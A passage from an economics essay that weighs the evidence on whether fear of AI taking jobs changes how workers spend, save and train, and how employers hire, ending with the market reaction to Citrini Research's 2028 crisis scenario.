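The best evidence for Shiller's warning comes from companies. Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, measured optimism by counting positive and negative words in the annual reports and earnings calls of American public companies. Optimistic firms increased their staff by 3.6 percentage points more than others, which means 36 extra jobs at a firm with 1,000 workers. The optimism also spread. When more firms were optimistic in one year, a firm was more likely to be optimistic in the next, even after Flynn and Sastry allowed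 for the economy's later performance.

The optimistic firms did worse afterwards. Their profits and share returns fell, and their sales forecasts were too high. This suggests that their managers didn't simply know good things about their firms that outsiders didn't. Flynn and Sastry also found that optimism had a similar effect on hiring at firms that changed chief executive because of a death, an illness or a voluntary retirement, which should have little to do with a firm's prospects. Their test is more direct than the one Barsky and Sims could make, because it follows the same firms' words, decisions and results.

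Flynn and Sastry then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. When some firms are too optimistic and hire more, they create demand for others, so even a pessimistic firm produces more. In the model, changes in optimism account for 32 percent of the fall in output in the recession of the early 2000s and 18 percent in the Great Recession. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how one firm's hiring affects the rest, and even if they are right, other causes explain most of the fall in both recessions. In a summary of the work, Flynn and Sastry (2025) call it a first attempt and say that economists still lack good tools for identifying stories and measuring how contagious they are.

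Flynn and Sastry's model also shows how a story could have an effect when there is only one equilibrium, unlike in Banerjee and Wang's region, where two outcomes are possible. Firms act on mistaken views of the economy, and the mistakes spread. For overall optimism, Flynn and Sastry found that a wave of pessimism could not take over permanently. They also tracked particular stories, including the recurring ones Shiller lists in his book, two of which are about machines taking jobs. Many of the stories they tracked were contagious enough to take over or die out depending on how many firms believed them at the start. But when Flynn and Sastry combined many such stories, overall optimism and output stayed stable.

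The link between optimism and hiring may not hold for AI. The optimistic managers in Flynn and Sastry's study expected good business and hired more people, but a manager who is optimistic about AI may expect good business with fewer employees.

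## What fear of AI does to workers' spending, saving and training

Shiller's warning begins with frightened workers, and American polls find more of them every year. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that 71 percent expected this over the next 20 years. Far fewer people worry about their own job. In Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), 27 percent of workers told Gallup that they worried technology could make their job obsolete.

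| Poll | Belief or worry | Latest | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, all adults | AI will reduce job opportunities | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
| Pew, all adults | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Quinnipiac, workers | AI may make my job obsolete | 30% | 21% in April 2025 |
| Gallup, workers | Technology could make my job obsolete | 27% | 20% a year before |

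Households have the most reason to cut spending when they fear for their own income, but only 10 percent of workers told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about their own job. Americans do seem more pessimistic about AI and work than people in most other countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that only two countries in a Pew comparison were more pessimistic.

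Some of this fear may come from how hard it is to find a new job, which makes even a small risk of losing the current one frightening. Brown and Rothschild (2026) report in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that new claims for unemployment benefits stayed below 200,000 for a month that autumn, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. But hiring was weak, and Americans put their chance of finding another job within three months of a layoff at 46 percent, close to a record low.

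### Fear and experience

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, measured the fear more precisely by asking workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. They surveyed 25,146 Americans in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. The average answer was 20 percent overall, 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who didn't, though non-users were not asked until the last wave.

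A minority of very worried people accounts for most of that average. Among non-users, 53 percent put the chance below 5 percent. If their answers averaged 2 percent, the rest must have averaged about 36 percent. The 20 percent also looks high because American workers in 2024 put their chance of losing a job for any reason at 13 percent a year, which works out to about 24 percent over two years. AI would therefore have to cause most of the job losses that workers expect. Some people probably also overstate small risks in surveys.

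Hartley and colleagues then checked whether the fears were coming true. They compared occupations that AI can help with a lot to those it can help with little, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Where predicted use of AI was 10 percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

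These results rule out mass layoffs but not smaller losses. The monthly rate of job loss could have risen by as much as 0.37 percentage points from its normal level of about 1.1 percent, which would mean about a third more people losing their jobs. The data on postings end in February 2025 and the data on layoffs in November 2025, so they don't cover the latest models. Comparing occupations also cannot detect a slump that hits all of them at once, as one caused by fear might.

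Workers' own reports suggest that few have lost jobs to AI so far. In a poll of 1,250 employed Americans, reported in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about 3 percent said they had. Between 2023 and 2026, 6 percent said they had moved into jobs that AI created, and 9 percent said they had received promotions linked to AI. However, the poll left out people who had lost a job and not found another.

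In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers who used AI more in their jobs also tended to think they were more likely to lose them. Each extra ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of job loss, even among people of similar age and education in the same broad occupation. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming or designing technology, and those with below-average fear were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who draft memos with AI see it as a helpful tool, while programmers who watch it write working code see it as a possible replacement.

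Fear could also lead people to use AI, if they practise with it to protect their jobs or if employers who plan cuts push them to use it. But an experiment supports the explanation that people learn from seeing what AI can do. In *Creative destruction* (2026), people designed games that competed for customers with games made entirely by AI. The designers expected to outsell the AI and changed their minds only after seeing its work. The AI's games then beat those of both amateurs and professionals, even when customers knew that AI had made them.

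If experience is the main source of fear, Shiller's appeal to executives to stop telling frightening stories will achieve little, because the fear would keep growing as more people used better models. Hartley and colleagues cannot say whether heavy users are right to fear for their jobs or whether AI will change those jobs without eliminating them.

### Hearing a frightening number

Stories can still be tested directly with an information experiment, which gives people different facts at random and compares what they then believe. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports one run for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In May and June 2024, the researchers surveyed full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan, mostly in office, engineering and creative jobs. One group read that a well-known study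 estimated that AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs, and another group read 47 percent. The original estimates were for jobs exposed to automation, which need not disappear, but the researchers avoided the word "exposed" because they thought it would confuse people.

Everyone forecast the share of jobs that AI would replace, before and after reading the figure. In Japan, people who read the larger figure expected AI to replace an average of 32.7 percent of jobs within ten years, compared with 29.6 percent among those who read the smaller one. In the United States, the averages were 36.9 and 33.7 percent. So a 33-point difference between the figures changed the average forecast by about 3 points. Fifty-nine percent of people in Japan and 46 percent in the United States did not change their ten-year forecast.

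Aoki and colleagues used these small shifts to estimate what happens when a person expects AI to replace more jobs:

| Belief or intention | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Higher | No significant change |
| Economic growth | No significant change | No significant change |
| Demand for the person's own job | No significant change | Lower within a year, mainly among graduates and older workers |
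| Wish to use AI at work | Stronger | No significant change |
| Wish to learn about AI | No significant change | No significant change |

The Japanese response looks more like adaptation than despair. Of those who read the larger figure, 75 percent wanted to use AI at work, compared with 70 percent of those who read the smaller one. Aoki and colleagues suggest that Japanese workers had more room to respond, since only 31 percent used AI privately, compared with 69 percent of Americans. Of the Americans who did not use AI at work, 89 percent already wanted to.

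The American results give Shiller little support, because people who expected more job losses did not become gloomier about growth in general. But the figures changed beliefs so little that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also included no questions about spending or saving, and it compared a high forecast with a low one, so it cannot show how hearing a forecast differs from hearing none.

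UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a similar result from an American survey in March 2024. Some people read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The dates barely changed people's estimates of when machines would do their own jobs. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

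One paragraph in a survey is a much weaker influence than two years of headlines, and polls show that beliefs have changed a good deal since these experiments. People also used AI more over that time, so the polls cannot show how much of the change came from news stories and how much from experience with AI.

### Saving for a rainy day

According to standard theory, a worker who fears for her job should spend less and save more. Suppose she earns $50,000 this year and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she will lose her job and get only $25,000 next year. If she cares equally about both years, earns no interest, and values an extra dollar half as much when she spends twice as much, she should save about $4,000, or 8 percent of her pay. About $2,500 of this makes up for the fall in her expected income to $45,000, and she would save that much even if she were certain to earn $45,000.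 The other $1,500 is precautionary saving in the strict sense, because she saves it only because she doesn't know which income she will get.

If the 10 percent of workers who are very concerned about AI all cut their spending by 8 percent, workers' total spending would fall by about 0.8 percent. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of the American economy, so the direct loss would be at most about half a percent of output. That would slow growth noticeably but would not by itself cause a recession.

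In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In surveys of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025, those who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a lower share of their earnings in the coming year, after the researchers adjusted for income, recent changes in saving and many other characteristics. This figure doesn't measure how much less they expected to save.

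The survey included few worried workers. Each wave reaches about 1,300 heads of household, some of whom have no job, and only about a tenth of workers feared for their own job in 2025. That leaves roughly a hundred worried people in the 2025 wave, and fewer in each group when the researchers divide them by age or sex. They found the strongest effects among men and people over 45, but warn that some of these groups were small.

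Worry about AI also explains very little of the decline in saving plans. The share of workers expecting to save less rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025. If a tenth of workers are worried and they are 8 points more likely to expect to save less, their worry adds less than 1 point to the total. Prices mattered more. In 2025, 41 percent of workers said they could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, and 35 percent of them expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of other workers. Workers who had this problem and also worried about AI were the most likely to expect to save less.

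Chapleau and colleagues suggest that many worried workers could not save more. Someone short of money may worry about everything, including AI, and have nothing to put aside. Better-paid workers were less likely to expect their saving to fall. The theory also assumes that the danger is some way off, as well as that people have spare income. A worker who expects to lose her job in the spring may plan to save more until then and live on her savings afterwards, and so save less over the year as a whole.

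The results don't necessarily refute Shiller, because people who save a smaller share of their income may still spend less in total if they expect to earn less. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 this year, spends $45,000 and saves $5,000, or 10 percent. Next year she expects to earn $44,000, spend $41,000 and save $3,000, or about 7 percent. She would report that she expects to save a lower share of her earnings, even though she expects to spend $4,000 less. The survey did not ask how much people planned to spend, and it recorded their plans rather than what they later did.

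The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) says the research it summarises runs counter to a common assumption in economics. That is true of workers' saving plans, but to test Shiller's argument, researchers would need to follow the spending of worried and unworried workers through their bank accounts.

### Whether spending follows belief

Studies of other fears show that people can cut their spending before anything bad happens to them. Hartley and colleagues cite research in which workers changed their spending in anticipation of layoffs. In a randomised experiment, researchers made some European households more uncertain about the economy, and those households cut their monthly spending sharply compared with the others. This closely matches the mechanism Romer proposed for 1929, though the experiment was not about AI.

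*Essays in Household Finance*, a University of Washington dissertation, compares truck drivers in areas more and less exposed to self-driving vehicles. Drivers in the more exposed areas worked longer hours and took part less in the mortgage market. Changes in household spending on alcohol and tobacco were also consistent with a rise in anxiety.

The fall in mortgages resembles Shiller's example of postponed house purchases. However, drivers' longer hours suggest that they were also earning what they could while the work lasted. Households can build up savings by working more as well as by spending less, and the extra earnings may support spending later. Areas exposed to self-driving vehicles may also differ from others in ways that affect house buying.

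People do not always change their spending when their beliefs about the economy change. Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou found in 2023 that Americans' expectations of economic growth depend on whether their preferred party holds the White House. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary of that work, this bias does not necessarily affect what people buy. A voter who predicts a bad economy under the other party may be expressing loyalty rather than planning to spend less.

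Some people may tell pollsters that AI will destroy jobs as a way of criticising technology companies, and still buy a car the next day. This seems less likely when people estimate the risk to their own job, since they can draw on what they know about their work. The 10 percent who are very concerned about their own jobs are therefore a safer guide to the threat to spending than the 70 percent who expect fewer jobs overall.

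### A race to own the machines

People might save much more than caution requires if they believed that their wealth on the day machines take over would determine their income from then on. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which everyone holds this belief, which is close to the one behind the "permanent underclass".

In the model, transformative AI may arrive in any year, with a probability that households know. When it does, AI replaces all human work, and the pay that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment:

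household's share = (k ÷ K)^λ ÷ the average of (k ÷ K)^λ over all households

Here k is the household's wealth, K is average wealth, and λ measures how strongly wealth affects the household's share of AI labour. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more wealth than another gets 10 percent more AI labour. If λ is 4, it gets 46 percent more.

Saving a dollar therefore brings two rewards, the usual return on an investment and a better position if AI arrives. The interest rate on a loan has to match both, because a lender gives up the chance to invest the money. Roughly,

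interest rate = return on capital + p × λ × V ÷ k

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year and V is the value of the future income from an average share of AI labour. Suppose p is 2 percent, λ is 1, V is $2 million and the household has $300,000. An extra dollar of wealth would then bring future income worth $6.67 if AI arrived, and a 2 percent chance of that is worth about 13 cents. Nobody would lend at 3 percent if saving in another form offered 13 points more.

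Maresca takes the probabilities from two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives AI a higher chance of arriving soon. He assumes that productivity would grow by 30 percent a year afterwards, compared with 1.8 percent before. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| Loan and forecast | λ = 0 (no race) | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
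|---|---|---|---|
| One year, Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| One year, Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 18.5% |
| Thirty years, Cotra | 7.2% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Thirty years, Metaculus | 5.7% | 12.5% | 15.4% |

Most of the increase comes from wealth mattering at all, and making it matter more adds little. The race also makes households save about 80 percent of the economy's output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. He expects real people would respond much less because of borrowing limits, differing beliefs and the gradual arrival of AI.

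Without the race, the same forecasts lead households to spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down its capital, because they expect AI to make everyone richer and have no reason to go without now. In this model, the forecasts encourage saving when households expect only the wealthy to share in the gains.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, they end up with the shares they would have had anyway. They would be better off if they could agree to save less. If AI never arrives, they will have spent less for years because of a mistaken forecast.

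Maresca's model does not produce the slump that Shiller fears, because firms sell everything they produce and money that households do not spend goes into new capital. A real economy might not have uses for so much saving, and interest rates of 10 percent or more would stop many families from buying homes and cars. The model also treats the arrival date as independent of what households do, though Maresca notes that investment probably affects the pace of AI development. People who buy technology shares to escape the underclass may therefore be helping to fund that development.

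The Boston Fed survey suggests that most worried workers are not in such a race, since they expect to save less. Maresca points out that his forecasts come from people who follow AI closely and that the average household probably expects life to go on much as before. The people most able to race have high incomes and strong beliefs about AI, like the engineers Sun met in San Francisco. If they buy more shares while worried workers with less money run down their savings, fear will widen the ownership divide even if AI never replaces most workers.

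### Training for work that may not last

Fear can push people towards training or away from it, depending on which jobs they think will survive. Suppose a course costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay and raises earnings by $10,000 a year for 30 years. Ignoring interest, the extra earnings total $300,000 if the new job is safe. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that AI will permanently eliminate the extra pay, the expected total falls to about $96,000, and the course is still worth taking. With a 20 percent chance each year, the expected total is about $50,000, less than the course costs.

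A bookkeeper who thinks AI threatens bookkeeping but not nursing has a good reason to retrain as a nurse. If she instead believes the full underclass theory, in which no trade is safe, she has little reason to train for anything that takes years to pay off.

The BIS experiment tested a mild version of this choice. Larger forecasts of job losses did not significantly change participants' desire to learn about AI, though they made Japanese workers more eager to use it. Many people had already begun learning, so the researchers could measure the effect only on those who had not, which left 532 people in the United States. The result is too imprecise to show that forecasts have no effect on learning.

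*Creative destruction* gives the best argument for warning people. The game designers in the paper enjoyed the work and did not see the competition coming. Workers in that position have no reason to change occupation until they have lost their income, and by then retraining is harder to afford. The researchers therefore call for early and frank public discussion of what AI will do to jobs. Shiller would presumably reply that the same discussion frightens people whose jobs are safe. Both could be right, so it would help to tell people which tasks and occupations are at risk instead of predicting general ruin.

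A warning is more useful to workers who can act on it. Jobs for the Future, an American non-profit that works on employment and education, surveyed workers in early 2026 and found that their anxiety about AI was rising while employers failed to provide training or guidance (Reese, 2026, *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing*). This fits Afrouzi and colleagues' model, in which firms provide too little learning.

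Young people have the most at stake, because they are still choosing what to study and will live with the choice for decades. They have also quickly become more pessimistic. Pew found that 73 percent of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. In the Quinnipiac poll the figure was 81 percent among people born between 1997 and 2008, the highest of any generation, although they knew the most about AI. These polls do not show whether pessimism has changed what young people study.

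Truck driving shows how such a change could happen. *Essays in Household Finance* found that the number of people getting commercial driving licences and employment in truck driving both fell disproportionately in areas more exposed to self-driving vehicles. Not paying for a licence may be sensible for one person, but if many people do the same, haulage companies will have fewer drivers to hire and will have to pay them more, giving the companies a stronger reason to buy self-driving trucks. Fear of these trucks would then bring them sooner, though the remaining drivers would earn more in the meantime.

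## Employers and investors who act on forecasts

An employer can cut staff before the software meant to replace them works. A layoff is an ordinary effect of technology if AI already does the work, but if the employer only expects AI to do it soon, the worker has lost a job because of a forecast that may be wrong.

### Cutting staff before the results are in

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so few of them based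 these forecasts on much experience.

American finance chiefs gave similar answers in a survey by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, with 44 percent of firms planning some AI-related job cuts in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The planned cuts came to about 502,000 jobs across the economy, or 0.4 percent of the total. American employers lay off about three times as many people in an ordinary month. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the director of the Duke survey, found that larger companies leaned towards cutting routine clerical jobs and smaller ones towards adding technical staff.

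Another survey is much more alarming. Tom's Hardware describes a Harvard Business Review poll of more than 1,000 executives in December 2025, in which over 600 said they had laid people off because of what they expected AI to do, rather than anything it had done. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports a study by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan in which 90 percent of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected gains from AI. The figures are so similar that the two reports probably describe the same survey, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

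It is hard to believe both that nine in ten firms have seen no effect on jobs and that nine in ten have cut or frozen hiring. Wording may explain part of the conflict, since an executive who cuts staff in anticipation of AI can truthfully say that AI has had no impact yet. Asking about cuts "in anticipation" of AI also encourages people to connect the two. The surveys may have reached different kinds of firm as well. Yotzov and colleagues' sample is about six times as large, and I would trust it more for the typical firm, but both surveys suggest that expectations are running ahead of results.

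Some employers slow hiring without expecting AI to replace anyone. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* describes a survey in which 75 percent of business leaders agreed that AI was no replacement for employees, yet 58 percent had slowed hiring until they knew more about its effects. Waiting can be sensible. Suppose hiring a clerk now would add $10,000 to a firm's profit this year, but the firm would lose $40,000 in training and severance if AI could do the job by next year. Hiring is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 25 percent. A manager who puts it at 30 percent will wait, although she thinks AI will probably not be able to do the job. Families reasoned the same way when they put off buying cars in 1929. Waiting means fewer jobs in the meantime, even if the forecast proves wrong.

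Early job cuts have not clearly raised returns. Angelo (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Eighty percent of the companies had reduced their workforce, but those companies were no more likely than the others to report higher returns. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, argues that layoffs made in the name of AI can cancel out the productivity gain firms hoped for. It may also be too soon to tell. Tom's Hardware cites a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in which 53 percent of chief executives said it was too early to judge AI's returns, up from 41 percent a year before. In the same survey, 67 percent of companies were still mainly planning or testing.

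A few firms have publicly backed away from replacing workers with AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the company's focus on cost had lowered quality, and it began recruiting people again. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts announced after it introduced an AI voice bot, and admitted that the jobs had never been redundant. These cases show that managers can overestimate AI, but the companies were using much weaker systems than today's, so the cases don't show that trying again would be a mistake.

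### AI as an excuse

Companies may also blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Employers cited AI as a reason for 55,000 of the cuts they announced in 2025, or 4.5 percent, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Fortune attributed some of the largest job cuts of early 2026, including 14,000 at Amazon and 1,700 at ASML, more to overstaffing than to automation.

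AI is an attractive excuse for layoffs because it can make a company seem ahead of its competitors to investors. If the company cut 5 percent of its staff because orders were falling, saying so would mean admitting to a problem. Outsiders can rarely check the AI explanation, since they do not see which tasks the departed staff did or who does them now.

Forrester calls this "AI-washing", but it uses the term both for firms that give a false reason and for firms that cut too early because they sincerely believe AI will take over. By Biggs's test, a forecast caused the loss only if the company would have kept the staff had it not held that belief about AI. The Challenger count cannot show which companies would have kept them. It also misses firms that stop replacing people who leave, because they have nothing to announce.

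False reasons for layoffs can still do the harm that Shiller describes, because a worker who reads that AI has taken 14,000 jobs cannot know that the company cut them because it had hired too many people in 2021.

### Telling tax advisers what machines can do

The surveys show what executives say about past decisions, and their answers may be excuses too. An experiment can test whether a forecast changes an employer's plans. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, ran one with German tax advisers, many of whom own small firms and so decide whom to hire. They used the official register to invite the whole profession between November 2024 and April 2025. The final sample had 1,736 respondents, and the median firm had nine employees.

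Each adviser first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could do. The researchers then showed some of them figures from the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, while a randomly chosen control group saw only their own estimates. The institute's figures were 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors. For clerks, 99 percent of respondents had guessed too low.

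Advisers who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 13 points for clerks and 9 points for their own profession. The table shows the control group's average and the effect of a typical change in beliefs.

| Employers' expectation or plan | Control group | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Growth in revenue | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Growth in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
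| Plan further training for staff | 76% | +5 points |
| Plan to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Hiring over three years, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No significant change |
| Dismissals over three years, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No significant change |
| Posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | No significant change |

The last row matters because it records what firms did. The researchers matched respondents to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no sign that the information had led firms to advertise less. However, so few firms posted a vacancy in those months that the data could not have revealed a small drop. The researchers can rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, roughly a seventh of the normal rate.

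German tax clerks have some protection from layoffs. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so an employer who dismissed one might struggle to find another. The law requires a licensed adviser for many filings, and clients like to deal with a person. An official schedule fixes most fees, so a firm that works faster earns more by taking on more clients. Where demand for a service is limited and workers are easy to replace, the same information could well lead to layoffs.

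The experiment also tested a narrower belief than the one in the models of self-fulfilling automation. Advisers learned what computers could do, but nothing about what other firms would do or whether their clients would still have money. Forecasts about other firms and clients' money are the kind that would push firms into a collective slump. The one hint of lower hiring came from firms that already used AI regularly. The information reduced their plans to hire as well as to dismiss people, so staff numbers could shrink slowly as people left.

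After learning that machines could do most of their clerks' work, employers expected profits to grow by about a quarter more than they otherwise would have, and wages by about a twentieth more. These results bear on the ownership divide because the firms' owners expected to keep nearly all of the gain.

### Young workers and the mix of jobs

If employers were already replacing people with AI on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing. The Yale Budget Lab compared the shares of American workers in each occupation over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In an account published by Brookings, the researchers described a broadly stable labour market. They had expected to find fewer people in the jobs most at risk if AI were automating work on a large scale, but they found no such decline. In early 2026 the lab still called the idea that AI was disrupting the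 job market "largely speculative".

This measure works for large changes, but it cannot detect a firm that keeps its senior accountants and hires other accountants instead of juniors.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. Like the Budget Lab, it found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

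The two findings are consistent. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of American workers, and only some of them work in exposed occupations, so a large gap in that group hardly affects the national mix.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Someone who trained as a programmer and works in a shop counts as employed, so employment figures alone understate the loss.

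The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* disputes that AI is responsible for young people's difficulties. Unemployment has also risen over the past three years for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. Eighty-five percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. This is a good argument against blaming AI for all of the difficulties, but it is weaker against Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because a general slowdown does not by itself explain why young workers in exposed jobs fell behind those in other jobs. Exposed occupations may have been more sensitive to high interest rates or to over-hiring after the pandemic, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap when they left out technology firms.

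The newest study, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), connects hiring to investors' expectations. It matched 34.8 million job advertisements by 1,784 American listed companies to OpenRouter data on AI agents' weekly token use. It measured a company's exposure by how well its shares did, after allowing for the whole market, in weeks when use of agents grew quickly. High exposure roughly means that investors expected the company to do relatively well out of agents. A company one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.1 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. After Anthropic released a much more capable version of its programming agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, the difference was 4.7 percent. Only junior and other non-senior jobs showed a significant decline, and advertised wages did not fall.

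Borri and colleagues found this pattern where Hartley and colleagues had found no significant fall in postings, but Hartley's postings data ended in February 2025, before agents were in wide use. Still, the largest effect was in health care, which few people would name as the industry most open to automation, so the exposure measure may pick up something besides AI. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so the study cannot show whether agents were already doing the work.

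The timing suggests that some firms acted early. More exposed firms posted fewer jobs from October 2025, the month after the release, when agents accounted for only 10 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 77 percent a year later. Companies can also use Claude Code without OpenRouter, so they may have been using agents more than this figure implies. Firms that stop hiring juniors because AI does their work look the same in all of these datasets as firms that stop because they expect AI to do it soon. To tell them apart, we would need to know which firms were using AI, and for what, before they changed their hiring.

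### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Investors reacted that month, although the report was labelled "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as if in June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026.

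The crisis begins with AI working well. Companies replace office staff with agents, their profits rise, and they spend the savings on more AI, which lets them cut more staff. A product manager who earned $180,000 at a software company ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Thousands of others do the same, which pushes down the pay of existing drivers. People who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them, which is the part of the story closest to Shiller's. Spending falls steeply because the best-paid 10 percent of Americans do more than half of it. Firms that sell to consumers then lose revenue and cut costs by buying more AI. Citrini Research calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but does not become income that households spend.

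The loop resembles the layoff trap of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, with two additions. First, shopping agents remove the fees and commissions that companies such as DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express depend on. Second, the losses spread through finance. Software companies default on loans from firms such as Blackstone and KKR, and banks begin to doubt that well-paid professionals can repay mortgages they took out on the assumption that their salaries would last.

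Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reports that a post promoting the essay got 19 million views in a day. Axios doubted that firms could cut staff so fast or that Washington would do so little about rising unemployment. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe, thought it useful to work through such risks, but he assumed by default that AI would not differ fundamentally from earlier shocks.

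The most detailed reply came from the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026). It noted that job ads for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year and that the share of Americans using AI daily at work was stable. It also argued that mass automation would make compute so scarce that people would be cheaper for some tasks, and that governments would step in. The evidence on adoption soon became outdated, as the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter rose tenfold between February and September. The price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling, which weakens the argument about compute.

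Citadel Securities' best objection is that output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because by an accounting rule everything an economy produces is bought by someone. If households buy less, then companies, the government or foreigners must be buying more. That rules out the strongest reading of "Ghost GDP", but it does not rule out a long squeeze on households. If consumer spending, about 70 percent of the American economy, fell by 5 percent, other spending would have to rise by 3.5 percent of GDP to keep output level. Investment in AI was about 2 percent of GDP in early 2026, so it would have to reach 5.5 percent to make up the difference alone. It is hard to imagine that happening quickly, and without it there would be a recession, as there is in the scenario in 2027.

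### What a one-day fall can show

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 percent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The Edge Singapore reported larger falls for companies in the essay, with DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone down at least 6 percent and Uber, Visa, Mastercard, Capital One and Apollo down at least 4 percent.

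| | Monday 23 February | Tuesday 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | +0.8% |
| IBM | −13.1% | +2.7% |
| American Express | At least −6% | Still falling in the morning |
| Mastercard | At least −4% | Still falling in the morning |
| Capital One | At least −4% | Rising strongly in the morning |

Choe (2026) reports in *The AI love-hate trade roars as Meta-AMD $100 billion deal cheers traders* that the index won back nearly three-quarters of its loss on Tuesday. IBM won back less than a fifth. ThinkAdvisor (2026) described the payment companies' mixed fortunes that morning.

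Besides the essay, The Edge Singapore mentioned uncertainty about tariffs and an announcement by Anthropic that Claude Code could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, but the essay does not mention IBM, and the COBOL announcement is a much better explanation. The essay also does not mention Datadog, CrowdStrike or Zscaler, software companies that each fell more than 9 percent according to Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*. The evidence that the essay moved share prices is better for the companies that Citrini Research did name. They fell several times as far as the market on the first trading day after publication, and they were in unrelated industries such as food delivery and private lending.

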